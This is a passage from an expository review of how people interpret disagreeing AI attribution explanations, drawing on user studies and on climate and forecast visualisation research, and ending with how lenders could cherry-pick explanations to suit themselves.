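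Someone still has to design the test, which Shanklin and colleagues break down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results. These choices are manageable when an applicant plans to close four accounts, but much harder when an auditor wants to divide the score among the features. If every method on the auditor's list splits joint effects equally, the methods will agree, but the auditor will still have to decide whether an equal split is fair.

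## How people act on explanations that conflict

A display is useful only if people make better decisions with it. Supporters of side-by-side displays expect a visible conflict to make readers examine the model more closely. Supporters of the other displays worry that readers will pick the result they like or give up on explanations altogether. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, but often with a different kind of conflict from the one in the loan example.

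When two attribution methods disagree, both can be correct, and so can the prediction they explain. By contrast, if two models make opposite predictions about the same case, or a chatbot gives two conflicting answers to one factual question, at least one of them is wrong, and the reader has a reason to doubt the AI.

### Choosing a method by its reputation

After their interviews, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study of how 25 people responded to conflicts between attribution methods. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and twelve were data scientists or engineers from three companies. Each saw five pairs of bar charts. The two charts in a pair came from different methods and showed how the seven COMPAS features contributed to a neural network's prediction about the same defendant. Participants could see the methods' names and follow links to the original papers.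 The researchers told participants to assume that the model's high-risk prediction was correct.

In 68% of their answers, participants judged that the two charts mostly or completely disagreed. Whenever they saw any disagreement, they had to say which method they would rely on or answer "it depends". Opinions differed on most pairs, but participants chose some methods far more often than others. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. When the plain gradient conflicted with SmoothGrad, they chose SmoothGrad or neither method.

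The most common reason participants gave for choosing one explanation over another, at 33%, was that one method was better in general, for example because it had a stronger theory or a more recent paper. Another 32% of the reasons were that one chart fitted the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

Many of these choices had little to do with what the charts showed, because a method's reputation is the same for every defendant. Someone who always trusts KernelSHAP is in effect using a single-method display without checking whether the method fits the question. In the loan example, an applicant who trusted only Shapley values would keep all ten accounts and be refused again.

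Intuition is also an unreliable test. One participant thought it unlikely that every feature had contributed to a positive classification. Another noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this could indicate biased data. A chart that looks wrong may accurately describe a model that works badly, and a reviewer who always prefers the more plausible chart will miss the problem.

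Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them followed a personal rule, such as using their favourite method or the one easiest to implement. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule or none at all, but that is only 12 of 14 people.

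Nobody in the study had to decide anything about a defendant, and there was no correct choice of method to score the answers against. The results therefore show how practitioners justify a choice, but not whether the choice misleads them.

### Choosing without knowing the method

People can't choose by reputation if they don't know which method produced an explanation. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university teachers, five of them in a pilot, about neural networks that used records of how students watched videos and answered quizzes to predict whether they would pass a course. For each course, the teachers saw three unnamed explanations of which features mattered. One came from LIME and one from SHAP, so the conflict was again between methods. The third was a decoy that the researchers made by taking another type of explanation and turning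 signs of passing into signs of failing. They told the teachers that all three came from state-of-the-art methods.

Each of the 21 teachers in the main study looked at two courses and chose the explanation they trusted most for each course. The table shows how many teachers chose each explanation. In the flipped course, students watched the lectures before class.

| Course | LIME | SHAP | Decoy |
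|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The decoy received 12 of the 42 choices, or 29%. Random guessing would have given it a third, so the teachers were hardly better than chance at avoiding an explanation that was wrong by design.

Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both courses. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the teachers trusted whichever explanation matched their beliefs about the course. That is plausible, but the direct evidence is weak. Before seeing any explanations, the teachers had named the features they expected to matter most for passing and failing, and these agreed with the explanation they later chose in only 26.49% of cases. Few repeat choices would be expected anyway, because the favourite method changed from course to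 course. If each teacher had chosen independently in the proportions shown in the table, about four would have picked the same method twice.

Later in the interviews, the teachers saw which features changed most in importance between their two courses. They rated these comparisons 4 and 3.81 out of 5 on average in the two versions of the study. Swamy and colleagues conclude that combined insights from all the explainers are more trustworthy than any single explainer. This would support an averaged display, but the teachers did not rate the single explainers on the same scale, and they were judging how two courses differed rather than what mattered in one. Eighteen of the 21 teachers thought of at least one way to improve a course, such as shortening the videos or spreading the exercises more evenly. Nobody tested whether these ideas would help students.

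The sample was small and came largely from the researchers' own networks. Still, the two studies together suggest that people often choose an explanation by the method's reputation when they know the methods, and by how convincing the content looks when they don't. Neither study let people check an explanation against the model or labelled each method with the question it answers, so they didn't test the best version of a side-by-side display.

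### Using disagreement to find faults

Engineers who want to debug a model have more use for disagreement. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, showed seven machine-learning developers conflicting rankings of a model's features. All the rankings came from SHAP, so the conflict was between ways of summarising one method's results across a whole dataset. There were four:

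- The mean absolute value is the average size of a feature's attributions, and the SHAP software uses it by default.
- The range is the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attributions.
- The typical range is the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out extreme cases.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest attributions.

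One model used US census records to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average attribution size, although they were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a smaller average but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses.

The developers first saw only the usual ranking by average size and described what the model had learned. They then saw all four rankings and reconsidered their answers. Five of the seven looked for features that the rankings disagreed on, either to learn more about the model or to start debugging it. One concluded that outliers in the data had pushed capital gains up the usual ranking. Another, who worked with a model of mortality risk, found a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20,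 which is hardly realistic and suggests missing or mistyped values.

Three developers also looked for agreement, and two described merging the rankings into one list of features that scored highly in every ranking. Some readers of a side-by-side display may therefore build their own consensus display, using a rule that nobody has written down or checked.

The four rankings made the developers less certain about what the model had learned. One said, "I'm not sure which one to trust". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect, because the developers' first answers relied too heavily on a few top features. Other plots had already shown how each feature's attributions varied, but the developers had remained confident. But everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt may have come from taking a second look. The study also didn't measure whether the developers' understanding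 became more accurate.

Their most common concern was time. One developer said that people in industry are often too busy to explore several rankings. The three experts who tried the side-by-side tool *XALIGN* asked for a plain-language summary to go with the charts. Two of them also expected to get more out of the tool with practice. A summary would save time, but it could hide the conflict again or misstate it, as the small language model in Pratama and Tseng's credit study did.

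### A second model that disagrees

The best-controlled evidence that conflict can reduce over-reliance comes from Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*. They asked 178 people to judge whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The conflict was between models: a linear model made the main prediction, and a neural network made the opposite one. LIME identified the words that had influenced each model. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups, which saw:

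- the main model's prediction alone
- the prediction with the words that supported it
- the same explanation, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- the prediction with the words for and against it, all from the main model

Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, which the researchers had picked from the 10% of test reviews on which the two models disagreed. The main model was right about 12 of the 20 and wrong about eight. Over-reliance was the share of the eight wrong predictions that a person followed.

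People who saw the second model's explanation over-relied significantly less than those who saw only the main model's supporting words (p < 0.001). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. This sounds like a pure gain, but simple arithmetic shows a cost. If a person follows a share *a* of the 12 correct predictions and a share *r* of the eight wrong ones, then

accuracy = [12a + 8(1 − r)] / 20

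If accuracy really was unchanged when *r* fell by 15 percentage points, *a* must have fallen by 10 points, so people rejected more of the model's correct predictions as well as more of its wrong ones.

Other figures from the study fit this reading. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.34 between the main model and the group that saw only the supporting words. It was 0.115 for 45 people who did the task without AI help, and similar for the group that saw the second model's explanation. That group seems to have relied largely on its own judgement. The unaided people were right 61% of the time, and no group with AI help did significantly better or worse.

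Ignoring the model did little harm in this experiment because its accuracy on the chosen reviews was only 60%, about the same as that of unaided people. Its accuracy across all the test reviews was 87%, so people who ignored it there would make many more mistakes. In normal use, though, the second model would disagree with only about one prediction in ten.

These results do not show that conflicting attribution methods would reduce over-reliance in the same way. The second model gave people a reason to think the first was wrong, because a review can't be both real and fake. Two attribution methods explain the same prediction, so their disagreement is not evidence against it. Their disagreement over accounts would not give a loan officer a good reason to overrule the model.

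The group that saw words for and against from the main model is a closer comparison, because only one model was involved. It over-relied significantly more than the group that saw the second model's explanation (p = 0.009), so conflicting evidence from one model was less effective than a conflicting prediction with its own evidence. No group saw the opposite prediction without highlighted words, so the prediction alone might have been enough. Reingold and colleagues used LIME for both models, so the experiment included no disagreement between methods.

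Disagreement between models may also make people think that something is broken. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) describes interviews with 20 learning scientists, five of them in a pilot. They imagined teaching a large course and getting advice about three students, first from two teaching assistants and then from two models. The models had the same design and accuracy (96.65%). The two advisers gave slightly different reasons for the first student and completely different reasons for the second. For the third, they also disagreed about how the student would do.

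The learning scientists were much more sensitive to inconsistency between the models than between the assistants. In the interviews, the researchers looked for the view, among other views, that assistants can reasonably disagree but disagreement between models means something is wrong with them. That conclusion about models would often be mistaken. Swamy's thesis also reports that models with the same data and design can produce vastly different explanations only because their training started from different random values.

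The comparison with human experts that supports side-by-side displays depends on how readers interpret disagreement. Keith's advice to carry each expert's view through to the decision works for readers who accept that competent experts can differ, but readers who see any conflict between computer programs as a malfunction may dismiss all the results. Labeling each method with the question it answers might prevent this, but the interviews didn't test such labels.

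### Conflicting answers from a chatbot

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people react when one model gives conflicting answers to the same question. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave a first answer and then read one, two or three passages that the researchers had adapted from ChatGPT's answers. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

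After adjustment for other differences between the groups, people who read conflicting passages rated the AI's ability 0.16 standard deviations lower (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23). Their comprehension scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher (0.07 to 0.20). Several participants said the contradiction made them stop and think about the text.

The gain in comprehension is small and depends on the analysis. People who read consistent passages and people who read conflicting ones had similar average scores. A difference appeared only after the researchers accounted for factors such as how many passages were correct and which came first, and it held for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. The score also depended partly on naming the right country, so it reflects both how well people understood the text and whether they found the correct answer.

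The researchers also recorded how many people switched from their first answer to the one in the passages. When three passages conflicted, the researchers used the majority answer. They left out conflicts between two passages, which have no majority. The table combines their figures.

| First answer and passages | Switched when all passages agreed | Switched when one of three disagreed |
|---|---|---|
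| First answer wrong, passages mostly or all right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| First answer right, passages mostly or all wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The conflict made people more likely to keep their first answer, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. As a result, some people kept a correct answer and others failed to correct a mistake. The groups are small, but the result resembles that of the hotel review experiment, where an opposing explanation reduced reliance without improving accuracy.

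People did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong, so the order of columns in a side-by-side display of attributions could affect what readers conclude. Some people also counted how many passages gave each answer. One participant was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". With attribution methods, this habit would favour whichever family of methods has the most columns.

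The experiment used one factual question and typically took less than seven minutes. But a later experiment, by Kim and colleagues in 2025, found a similar benefit. A language model's explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while inconsistencies reduced reliance on the incorrect ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises that result and adds another experiment.

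In one study, 125 high-school graduates judged answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The table shows three of the five groups of 25. Another language model wrote either an argument for the answer or arguments for and against it, so the conflict did not come from disagreement between models or methods.

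| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer with an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer with arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. A good display should have this effect, which neither the hotel review experiment nor the Nobel question showed.

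The evidence is weak, though. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The benefit also did not extend to people who said they already knew the solution. Among them, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. There were probably few such cases, because Palod and colleagues had recruited people who would find the problems too hard.

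Their result also seems to conflict with the hotel review experiment, in which highlighting one model's words for and against did not work as well as using a second model. Written arguments may be easier to weigh than highlighted words. A loan tool could turn the attributions into two short statements, one for closing accounts and one against, but someone would have to check that the statements matched what the model does.

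### Changing only the display

None of these experiments kept a conflict between attribution methods the same and changed only how people saw it. *Show or Suppress?* (2021), by Danding Wang, Wencan Zhang and Brian Lim, varied the display, but for uncertain measurements of the input features, not a conflict between methods, models or outputs. One design showed how uncertain each attribution was. The other reduced the attributions of features with uncertain measurements and shifted them to other features. In interviews and experiments, the researchers found benefits from reducing these attributions moderately, and concerns about showing the uncertainty.

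That gives some support to consensus displays, which also play down doubtful features. But a disputed attribution differs from an uncertain measurement. In the loan example, the lender knows exactly how many accounts the applicant has.

None of these studies followed reviewers who used several interpretability tools to audit a model and decide whether to approve it. The developers in Okeson and colleagues' study came closest, but they spent only about an hour with models that were not their own, and the researchers had not planted any faults for them to find. In an audit experiment, researchers could plant known faults and compare how many of them reviewers find with one tool and with several.

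An experiment on displays could use decisions like those in the loan example. Researchers can check whether closing accounts is the right decision by running the model again. The experiment should also include decisions that the disagreement doesn't affect, such as whether the applicant's score meets the lender's cut-off. If people make better decisions about accounts but also start to doubt the cut-off decision, the display has only made them more sceptical in general.

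## What readers take from averages, ranges and full sets of results

Climate and forecasting researchers have varied only the display while keeping the disagreement between results the same, which the studies of AI explanations did not do. Their experiments test assumptions on which the four positions differ. Averaged displays that mark disagreement and consensus displays that mark disputes work only if readers notice and understand the marks, while side-by-side displays work only if readers can use several results at once.

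### An average map of Botswana

In *Communicating future climate projections of precipitation change*, Daron, Lorenz and colleagues (2021) surveyed 167 people who work directly with climate projections, such as scientists, consultants and technical officials. About half produced projections themselves, and 85% had a master's degree or a doctorate. The survey used maps of how rainfall in southern Africa might change by mid-century under a high-emissions scenario.

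After an introductory map from a single model, respondents saw three displays based on the same nine climate models. The first showed the average change, the second summarised the range in three maps, and the third showed all nine models separately. Daron and colleagues randomly divided the respondents into four groups of 38 to 50 people, and each group saw its own version of each display. Two groups saw the average without marks. The third group saw stippling, and the fourth saw hatching, wherever at least seven of the nine models agreed on the sign of the change.

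After each display, respondents gave the range of rainfall change they would report to policymakers in Botswana. Fewer than two thirds of the models agreed on whether Botswana would become wetter or drier, so the average map had no marks there. Yet only 8% of the stippling group and 12% of the hatching group gave a range that included an increase. When respondents saw all nine maps, their average range ran from 25% less rain to 31% more. People who produced projections did not answer significantly differently from other users.

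These respondents could read maps. On the average map, 97% read the value at a given point to within one colour step. Before seeing any maps, they had rated how useful three kinds of information about uncertainty would be to policymakers. They gave the highest rating, 7.1 out of 10, to the share of models that agree on the direction of change, but most then failed to use that information when they were shown it.

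The design of the marks may be partly to blame. They showed where the models agreed, so readers had to infer disagreement from the absence of marks. The IPCC's 2021 maps put lines over the doubtful areas instead, a design that Daron and colleagues did not test. The marks in their study did affect how people read the places they covered. When the average was drawn as smooth contours, 46% of people who saw hatching named South Africa as the country with the greatest drying, compared with 10% of those who saw no hatching.

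A loan tool could easily have this problem. If it put a tick beside missed payments and repayment history but not beside open accounts, the loan officer would have to work out what the missing tick meant. If the tool instead showed the words "methods disagree on direction" beside open accounts, the officer wouldn't have to infer anything.

### Summaries of the range

The three-map summaries differed in how much of the range they included. The table shows how useful respondents thought each display would be to a national policymaker, on a scale from 0 to 10.

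| What the three-map summary showed | Average map | Three-map summary | All nine maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driest, middle and wettest model | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Minimum, mean and maximum at each place | 6.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at each place | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles at each place | 6.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

People whose summary included the extremes gave ranges for Botswana that did not change significantly when they saw all nine maps. The two groups shown percentiles instead gave significantly narrower ranges from the summary than from the full set, and the difference was very large for the group shown the 25th to 75th percentiles. A summary can therefore convey the spread about as well as nine separate maps, but only if it includes the extremes. This supports the averaged display if its spread bar runs from the lowest result to the highest.

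Respondents rated the 25th to 75th percentile version, which hid the most, highest of the four for credibility and usefulness, and 60% said they would use it in their work. But nobody who saw it named Botswana as the country with the greatest potential for much wetter conditions, while most of the people who saw the extremes did.

A loan tool that showed only the middle half of the results would have a similar fault. For open accounts, the four scaled attributions are −0.07, −0.07, +0.08 and +0.28. With the usual interpolation, the middle half runs from −0.07 to +0.13. This leaves out the +0.28 from gradient times input, the method that gives accounts the most weight.

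The full set had drawbacks too. Respondents rated it less useful, and more of them were unable or reluctant to summarise it. This showed in 32 of the 105 comments on the nine maps (30%), compared with 19 of the 137 on the average (14%). Nine people refused to give policymakers any information based on the full set, compared with five for the average. Some feared that it would confuse policymakers, while one called it "the most honest way of displaying this type of model output". Respondents rated the full set about as scientifically credible as the average, so they seem to have found it believable but hard to use.

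Everyone saw the full set last, so fatigue or the earlier displays may have affected these ratings. In the two groups without marks, the ranges may have been narrow because an average alone contains no information about the spread. Some people adjusted their answers for the audience. One left out the 10th and 90th percentiles because they were "likely to lead to panic rather than action".

Units also affected readers' answers. Two groups saw the introductory map in millimetres of rain per day, and the other two saw the same projection in percentages. For Angola, the most common answer was "mixed changes" with millimetres (45% and 56%) and "no change" with percentages (71% and 72%). A loan tool similarly has to choose whether to show attributions in points of the risk score or as shares of a method's total attribution. Under removal, the share for accounts is −0.07, which looks negligible,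 but in points it is −1, twice the half point that separates the applicant from approval.

### What readers assume about the inside of a range

A bar or band shows the range of the results but not how they are distributed within it. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers tended to assume a bell curve. The experiment had 440 participants after exclusions, who saw temperature forecasts from 22 climate models in one of four forms: a line for every model, nine representative lines, a median with a band for 95% of the forecasts, or a median with bands for 95% and 50%. Some sets of forecasts were real, and the researchers altered others so that the forecasts were evenly spread, formed a bell curve or split into two clusters.

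People who saw all 22 lines were generally better at identifying the true shape. The gap was largest for evenly spread forecasts, where their estimated chance of a correct answer was 64 percentage points higher than with the double band. When the forecasts did not form a bell curve, people who saw the double band were more likely than those who saw lines to choose a bell curve anyway.

The test probably favoured the lines, because the answer options were also drawn as lines, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. Consistent with this, when the forecasts formed a bell curve, people who saw bands recognised it less often than people who saw lines, even though the bands should have given them an advantage. In a second question, the options were dots for the final year only, and the differences were smaller and less consistent.

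With only four attribution methods, a tool can put a dot for each result on the spread bar so that readers don't have to guess where the results are. The dots matter most when the results fall into two groups, because a reader who imagines a bell curve will expect most of them to be near the average.

Showing only an average is worse still. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (2024, also listed as *Striking a Balance*) asked people to predict deaths from an unnamed disease four weeks ahead. The charts used real COVID-19 forecasts, so the researchers could compare each answer with what happened. The first experiment, with 695 people, compared seven designs. People who saw only the average gave ranges 43% narrower than people who saw every forecast, and the odds that their range contained the actual number were about 82% lower. They were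 also more surprised by the outcome. However, they found the chart easier to understand and trusted it about as much, so asking people which chart they liked would not have revealed the problem.

People predicted most accurately from a chart that showed a sample of the forecasts. Their typical error was 16% lower than with a chart of all the forecasts, and the ranges they gave were no wider. The researchers had tested the sample chart seven weeks after the others, on a younger group, so they repeated the comparison with 389 new people. This time the error was 11% lower, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

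### How many results to show

In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) varied the number of forecasts on a chart. In November 2021, 200 Americans rated their trust, from 0 to 100, in 16 charts of COVID-19 deaths. Fifteen charts showed between one and 15 forecasts, and the other showed a median with a 95% interval. Among the charts with several forecasts, trust rose with the number of lines and levelled off at about six to nine. But people trusted the interval most and the single median forecast second. They trusted the chart with two forecasts least, rating it about 36 points below the interval.

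Deaths fell by 32% over the next two weeks, but people who saw the most trusted charts, the interval and the single forecast, were among the least likely to predict a fall. In a second experiment, 49 of 99 people said they were unsure which way deaths would go when they saw two forecasts, but only five were unsure when they saw the interval.

These predictions are weak evidence about which chart is best, because Padilla and colleagues scored them against a single two-week period. If deaths had held steady, the ranking might have differed. The levelling-off at six to nine also did not clearly appear in the second experiment when the forecasts lay close together, and with 12 or more lines in that narrow range, most people could no longer count them.

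A third experiment tested whether people understood the interval they had trusted. Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same band but labelled it as a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% confidence interval. Average trust was 51, 53, 70 and 67, respectively. People reacted to the label, but hardly distinguished 25% from 50% or 95% from 99%. Readers could similarly misunderstand a loan tool that reports "50% agreement" on the direction of a feature's effect, especially since 50% is the lowest value that sign agreement can have. A count, such as "two methods give a positive effect and two give a negative effect", is harder to misread.

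Readers' uncertainty when shown two forecasts suggests a risk in the proposal to show a loan applicant only removal and gradient times input. Unless each number is labelled with what it measures, +5 and −1 would look like rival forecasts, and half the applicants might not know what to conclude.

*Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 500 people each, on how people reconcile two or four forecasts. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others treated one as the winner and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the drawing, such as the point where two shapes crossed or the cap at the end of a bar. Readers who see results side by side may therefore still average them or pick one, without saying so.

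### Clusters and outliers

How results are arranged also affects which ones people use. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) gave people a fictional budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from the cold. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so sending blankets made sense whenever the chance of a freezing night was at least 20%.

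In the first experiment, 156 people saw either several forecasts or only the outer limits of the set. Sarma and colleagues estimated how each group weighed the worst forecast against the best, on a scale from 0 (following only the worst) to 1 (following only the best). People who saw all the forecasts scored 0.26, and those who saw only the limits scored 0.23. Both groups were cautious, and the display made practically no difference to their decisions.

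That changed when the forecasts were unevenly spread. In a second experiment, with 142 people, most forecasts lay near one extreme, with an outlier at the other. The estimate was 0.14 when the cluster was near the worst case and 0.64 when it was near the best case. With the cluster near the best case, about 39% of people seem to have almost ignored the worst forecast. Many said they followed the majority or the average.

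Following a cluster of forecasts is reasonable if they are independent, but attribution methods from the same family cluster because they are related. Suppose a loan tool showed gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and several variants of them beside removal. Only removal would give a negative number for accounts, and many readers would probably discount it. Yet removal is the result that would correctly lead the applicant not to close every account. Showing one method from each family, or grouping the dots by family, would make this mistake less likely.

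Fading the less important results has a similar effect. In their second experiment, with 796 people, Zou and colleagues made isolated forecasts thinner or fainter than central ones. Neither change consistently affected how well people recognised the overall shape. But when the outlying lines were faint, people tended to choose a lower value as the realistic upper limit, although only 2% said they couldn't see the faintest lines. The effect was clearest at the second-faintest setting, and thinner lines did not reliably produce it. If a designer fades methods with low weights, readers will probably treat those methods as less plausible, which is justified only if the weights measure quality. In this experiment, the weights measured only how close each forecast was to the others.

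### Conflicting numbers and vague ranges

A spread bar and a row of separate results can contain the same extremes but feel very different. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, examined this difference with forecasts of sea-level rise at Californian ports. In the first study, each of 130 students saw three pairs of expert forecasts:

- a conflicting pair, in which one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40
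- a vague pair, in which both experts predicted between 10 and 40 inches
- a mixed pair, in which one predicted 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40.

All three pairs had the same midpoint and the same extremes. Students were most confident in their own estimates after seeing the vague pair (4.28 on a seven-point scale) and least confident after the conflicting pair (3.78). They also rated the vague pair as more credible, more complete and more likely to be accurate. When they could insure a bet on their estimate, they were more likely to commit to buying insurance after seeing the conflicting pair.

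The psychologist Michael Smithson described this pattern in 1999 as conflict aversion. People generally dislike precise sources that contradict each other more than vague sources that agree. The effect on behaviour is less certain than the effect on ratings. In Benjamin and Budescu's second study, with 937 people, the gap in confidence shrank to 4.39 against 4.23, and the difference in insurance choices was no longer significant. They also describe a 2011 study by Cabantous and colleagues, in which American insurers tended to set higher premiums for catastrophic risks such as floods when estimates conflicted, but for house fires when estimates were vague.

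If loan applicants react in the same way, they will be more comfortable with one bar from −1 to +5 than with four separate numbers. This would make the averaged display more popular, but not more accurate. The bar could even mislead applicants into thinking that every method was unsure about accounts, when each gave an exact figure. Applicants may also draw harsher conclusions from a conflict than officers do. According to research that Benjamin and Budescu cite, people who know less about a topic and are less comfortable with numbers are more likely to blame experts' disagreement on incompetence.

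The second study also tested 30 mixed pairs and found that ratings depended largely on whether the two ranges overlapped. When the ranges overlapped or one lay inside the other, people rated the pair similarly to the vague pair. When the ranges only touched or had a gap between them, people rated the pair similarly to the conflicting pair.

When a display adds error bars to a sampling-based method, poor sampling can make attribution methods look more consistent than they are. A Shapley value for accounts, estimated from 100 random orders, would have a 95% interval from about −1.24 to +0.24. This interval contains removal's value of −1, so the two methods would appear to agree. With 10,000 orders, the interval would shrink to about −0.57 to −0.43 and no longer contain −1.

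### Chart types and symbols

Bannister, Blackwell and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections*, compared ten ways of drawing the same temperature projections from 15 climate models. They asked 380 people to read off the average, minimum and maximum, rate their confidence and choose between pairs of charts. A dot plot ranked first and a heat map last for accuracy, for confidence and ease, and for preference. Box plots also did well, and line charts ranked in the middle, probably because the lines overlapped.

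The second dot plot had error bars based on the standard deviation, so nobody could read the minimum or maximum from it. Fewer than 10% of the people who saw it recognised this. The rest gave an answer anyway, and their confidence stayed fairly high. A spread bar on an attribution chart therefore needs a label such as "lowest to highest of four methods". Without one, many readers will assume that the bar shows the full range, even if it is based on the standard deviation.

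Half of the participants were scientists, and only 18 were decision-makers or environmental managers. In estimating the average, the decision-makers made errors about twice as large as the scientists' errors, and the general public made errors about one and a half times as large as the scientists'. The figure for decision-makers is imprecise because the group was so small. The tasks also involved reading numbers from a chart, which is only one part of deciding what to do about them.

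In *Guidance for representing uncertainty on global temperature change maps* (2016), Retchless and Brewer tested eight ways of showing temperature change and its uncertainty in the same place on a map. They asked people to rank regions by each. Using colour for temperature change and a pattern for uncertainty kept the two most distinct. Spots laid over the colours gave the best rankings of uncertainty and the second-best rankings of temperature change, and people liked them most. Paler or duller colours also conveyed uncertainty well, but made it harder to judge temperature change.

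The same principle is a reason not to shorten or fade an attribution bar to show that methods disagree. A separate symbol or a few words can mark the disagreement, while the bar's length still shows the size of the attribution.

*Effects of emotional narratives and uncertainty visualization on non-experts' trust* (Bazzurri, Kapaj and Fabrikant, 2026) reports preliminary results from 61 people recruited in a university geography department. They trusted climate maps more when dots showed how certain the projections were, and whether the dots formed a grid or lay at random made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the fear that admitting uncertainty destroys trust, but the Botswana example shows that people can see such marks and still not use them.

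### Forecasts have an outcome to match

Most of these experiments were about a quantity with one true value, such as the number of deaths in four weeks' time. Averaging the forecasts by eye is a sensible way to estimate that value, and a wider range is more likely to contain it. A larger number of forecasts can also be a sign of thoroughness. These lessons apply to attributions only when the methods estimate the same number, as KernelSHAP and sampling from random orders do.

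Findings about forecasts don't apply to the four methods in the loan example, because those methods have no common true value. An applicant who averaged the methods' unscaled results for accounts would get +1 and might close all ten accounts, which would raise the risk. The finding that trust levels off at six to nine forecasts is also not a reason to show six methods.

Findings about how people see a chart are more likely to carry over, because they don't depend on what the numbers mean. People overlooked the meaning of unmarked areas, took the visible edge of a band as the limit and discounted isolated results. A chart of three credit features has more room than a map, so it can show disagreement without hatching that readers have to interpret. Each feature can have its own row, with a labelled dot for each method, a line from the lowest to the highest, and a note if the methods disagree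 on the direction.

Attributions for images are themselves maps, so the research on map symbols applies to them almost directly. A chest X-ray has far too many pixels to give each one a row of dots, and most tools already colour the attributions as a heat map. Heat maps did badly when people had to read off exact values, but a radiologist mainly needs to know which areas mattered. A tool could use colour for the average attribution and lay spots over the areas where the methods disagree, with a legend explaining both.

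## Who chooses the method and what the law asks of them

A hospital and its radiologists both want to know which areas of an X-ray a network relied on, so neither gains from a misleading map. But a lender's interests can conflict with a refused applicant's, because the lender chooses the software, settings and display for an explanation that the applicant may use to contest the refusal. This conflict matters most for the question-first approach, which works only if whoever picks the method wants the question answered.

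Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first setting cooperative and the second adversarial. Debugging and scientific research are usually cooperative, and loan refusals are their standard example of an adversarial setting. But the same lender can be in both positions. It gains if a refused applicant reapplies and qualifies, so the two sides partly agree on what the applicant should change. They want opposite things when the applicant suspects discrimination.

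### Picking the explanation that suits the provider

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou argue in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that disagreement between explanations lets a provider choose a convenient one without changing the model or saying anything false. The provider can switch to another method, change a method's settings or software, or rerun a method that uses random samples until it gets a result it likes.

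In the loan example, the exact Shapley value for open accounts is −0.5, but an estimate from 100 random orders is positive about once in eleven runs. A lender that wanted a positive number could easily rerun the estimate, and would have roughly an 85% chance of getting at least one in 20 runs.

Goethals and colleagues illustrate switching with a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. They compared algorithms that look for changes to the applicant's file which would reverse the decision. One algorithm changed only the bank account and another only the applicant's other investments. They conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. In this example, that is true mainly because one algorithm changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. However, they cite a larger study that found the same across several datasets and models.

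The first of the three motives they describe is to avoid liability. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that they would have been approved with double the income, without mentioning that they would also have been approved if they belonged to the favoured group. A car manufacturer could choose the explanation of a crash that points to human error instead of a design flaw.

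A provider may also want to promote its beliefs. Someone who favours strict immigration rules could explain a model of immigrants' integration by stressing language skills and employment and playing down government support. An employer could suggest easy changes to the candidates it likes and impossible ones to older candidates, even if the model treats everyone alike.

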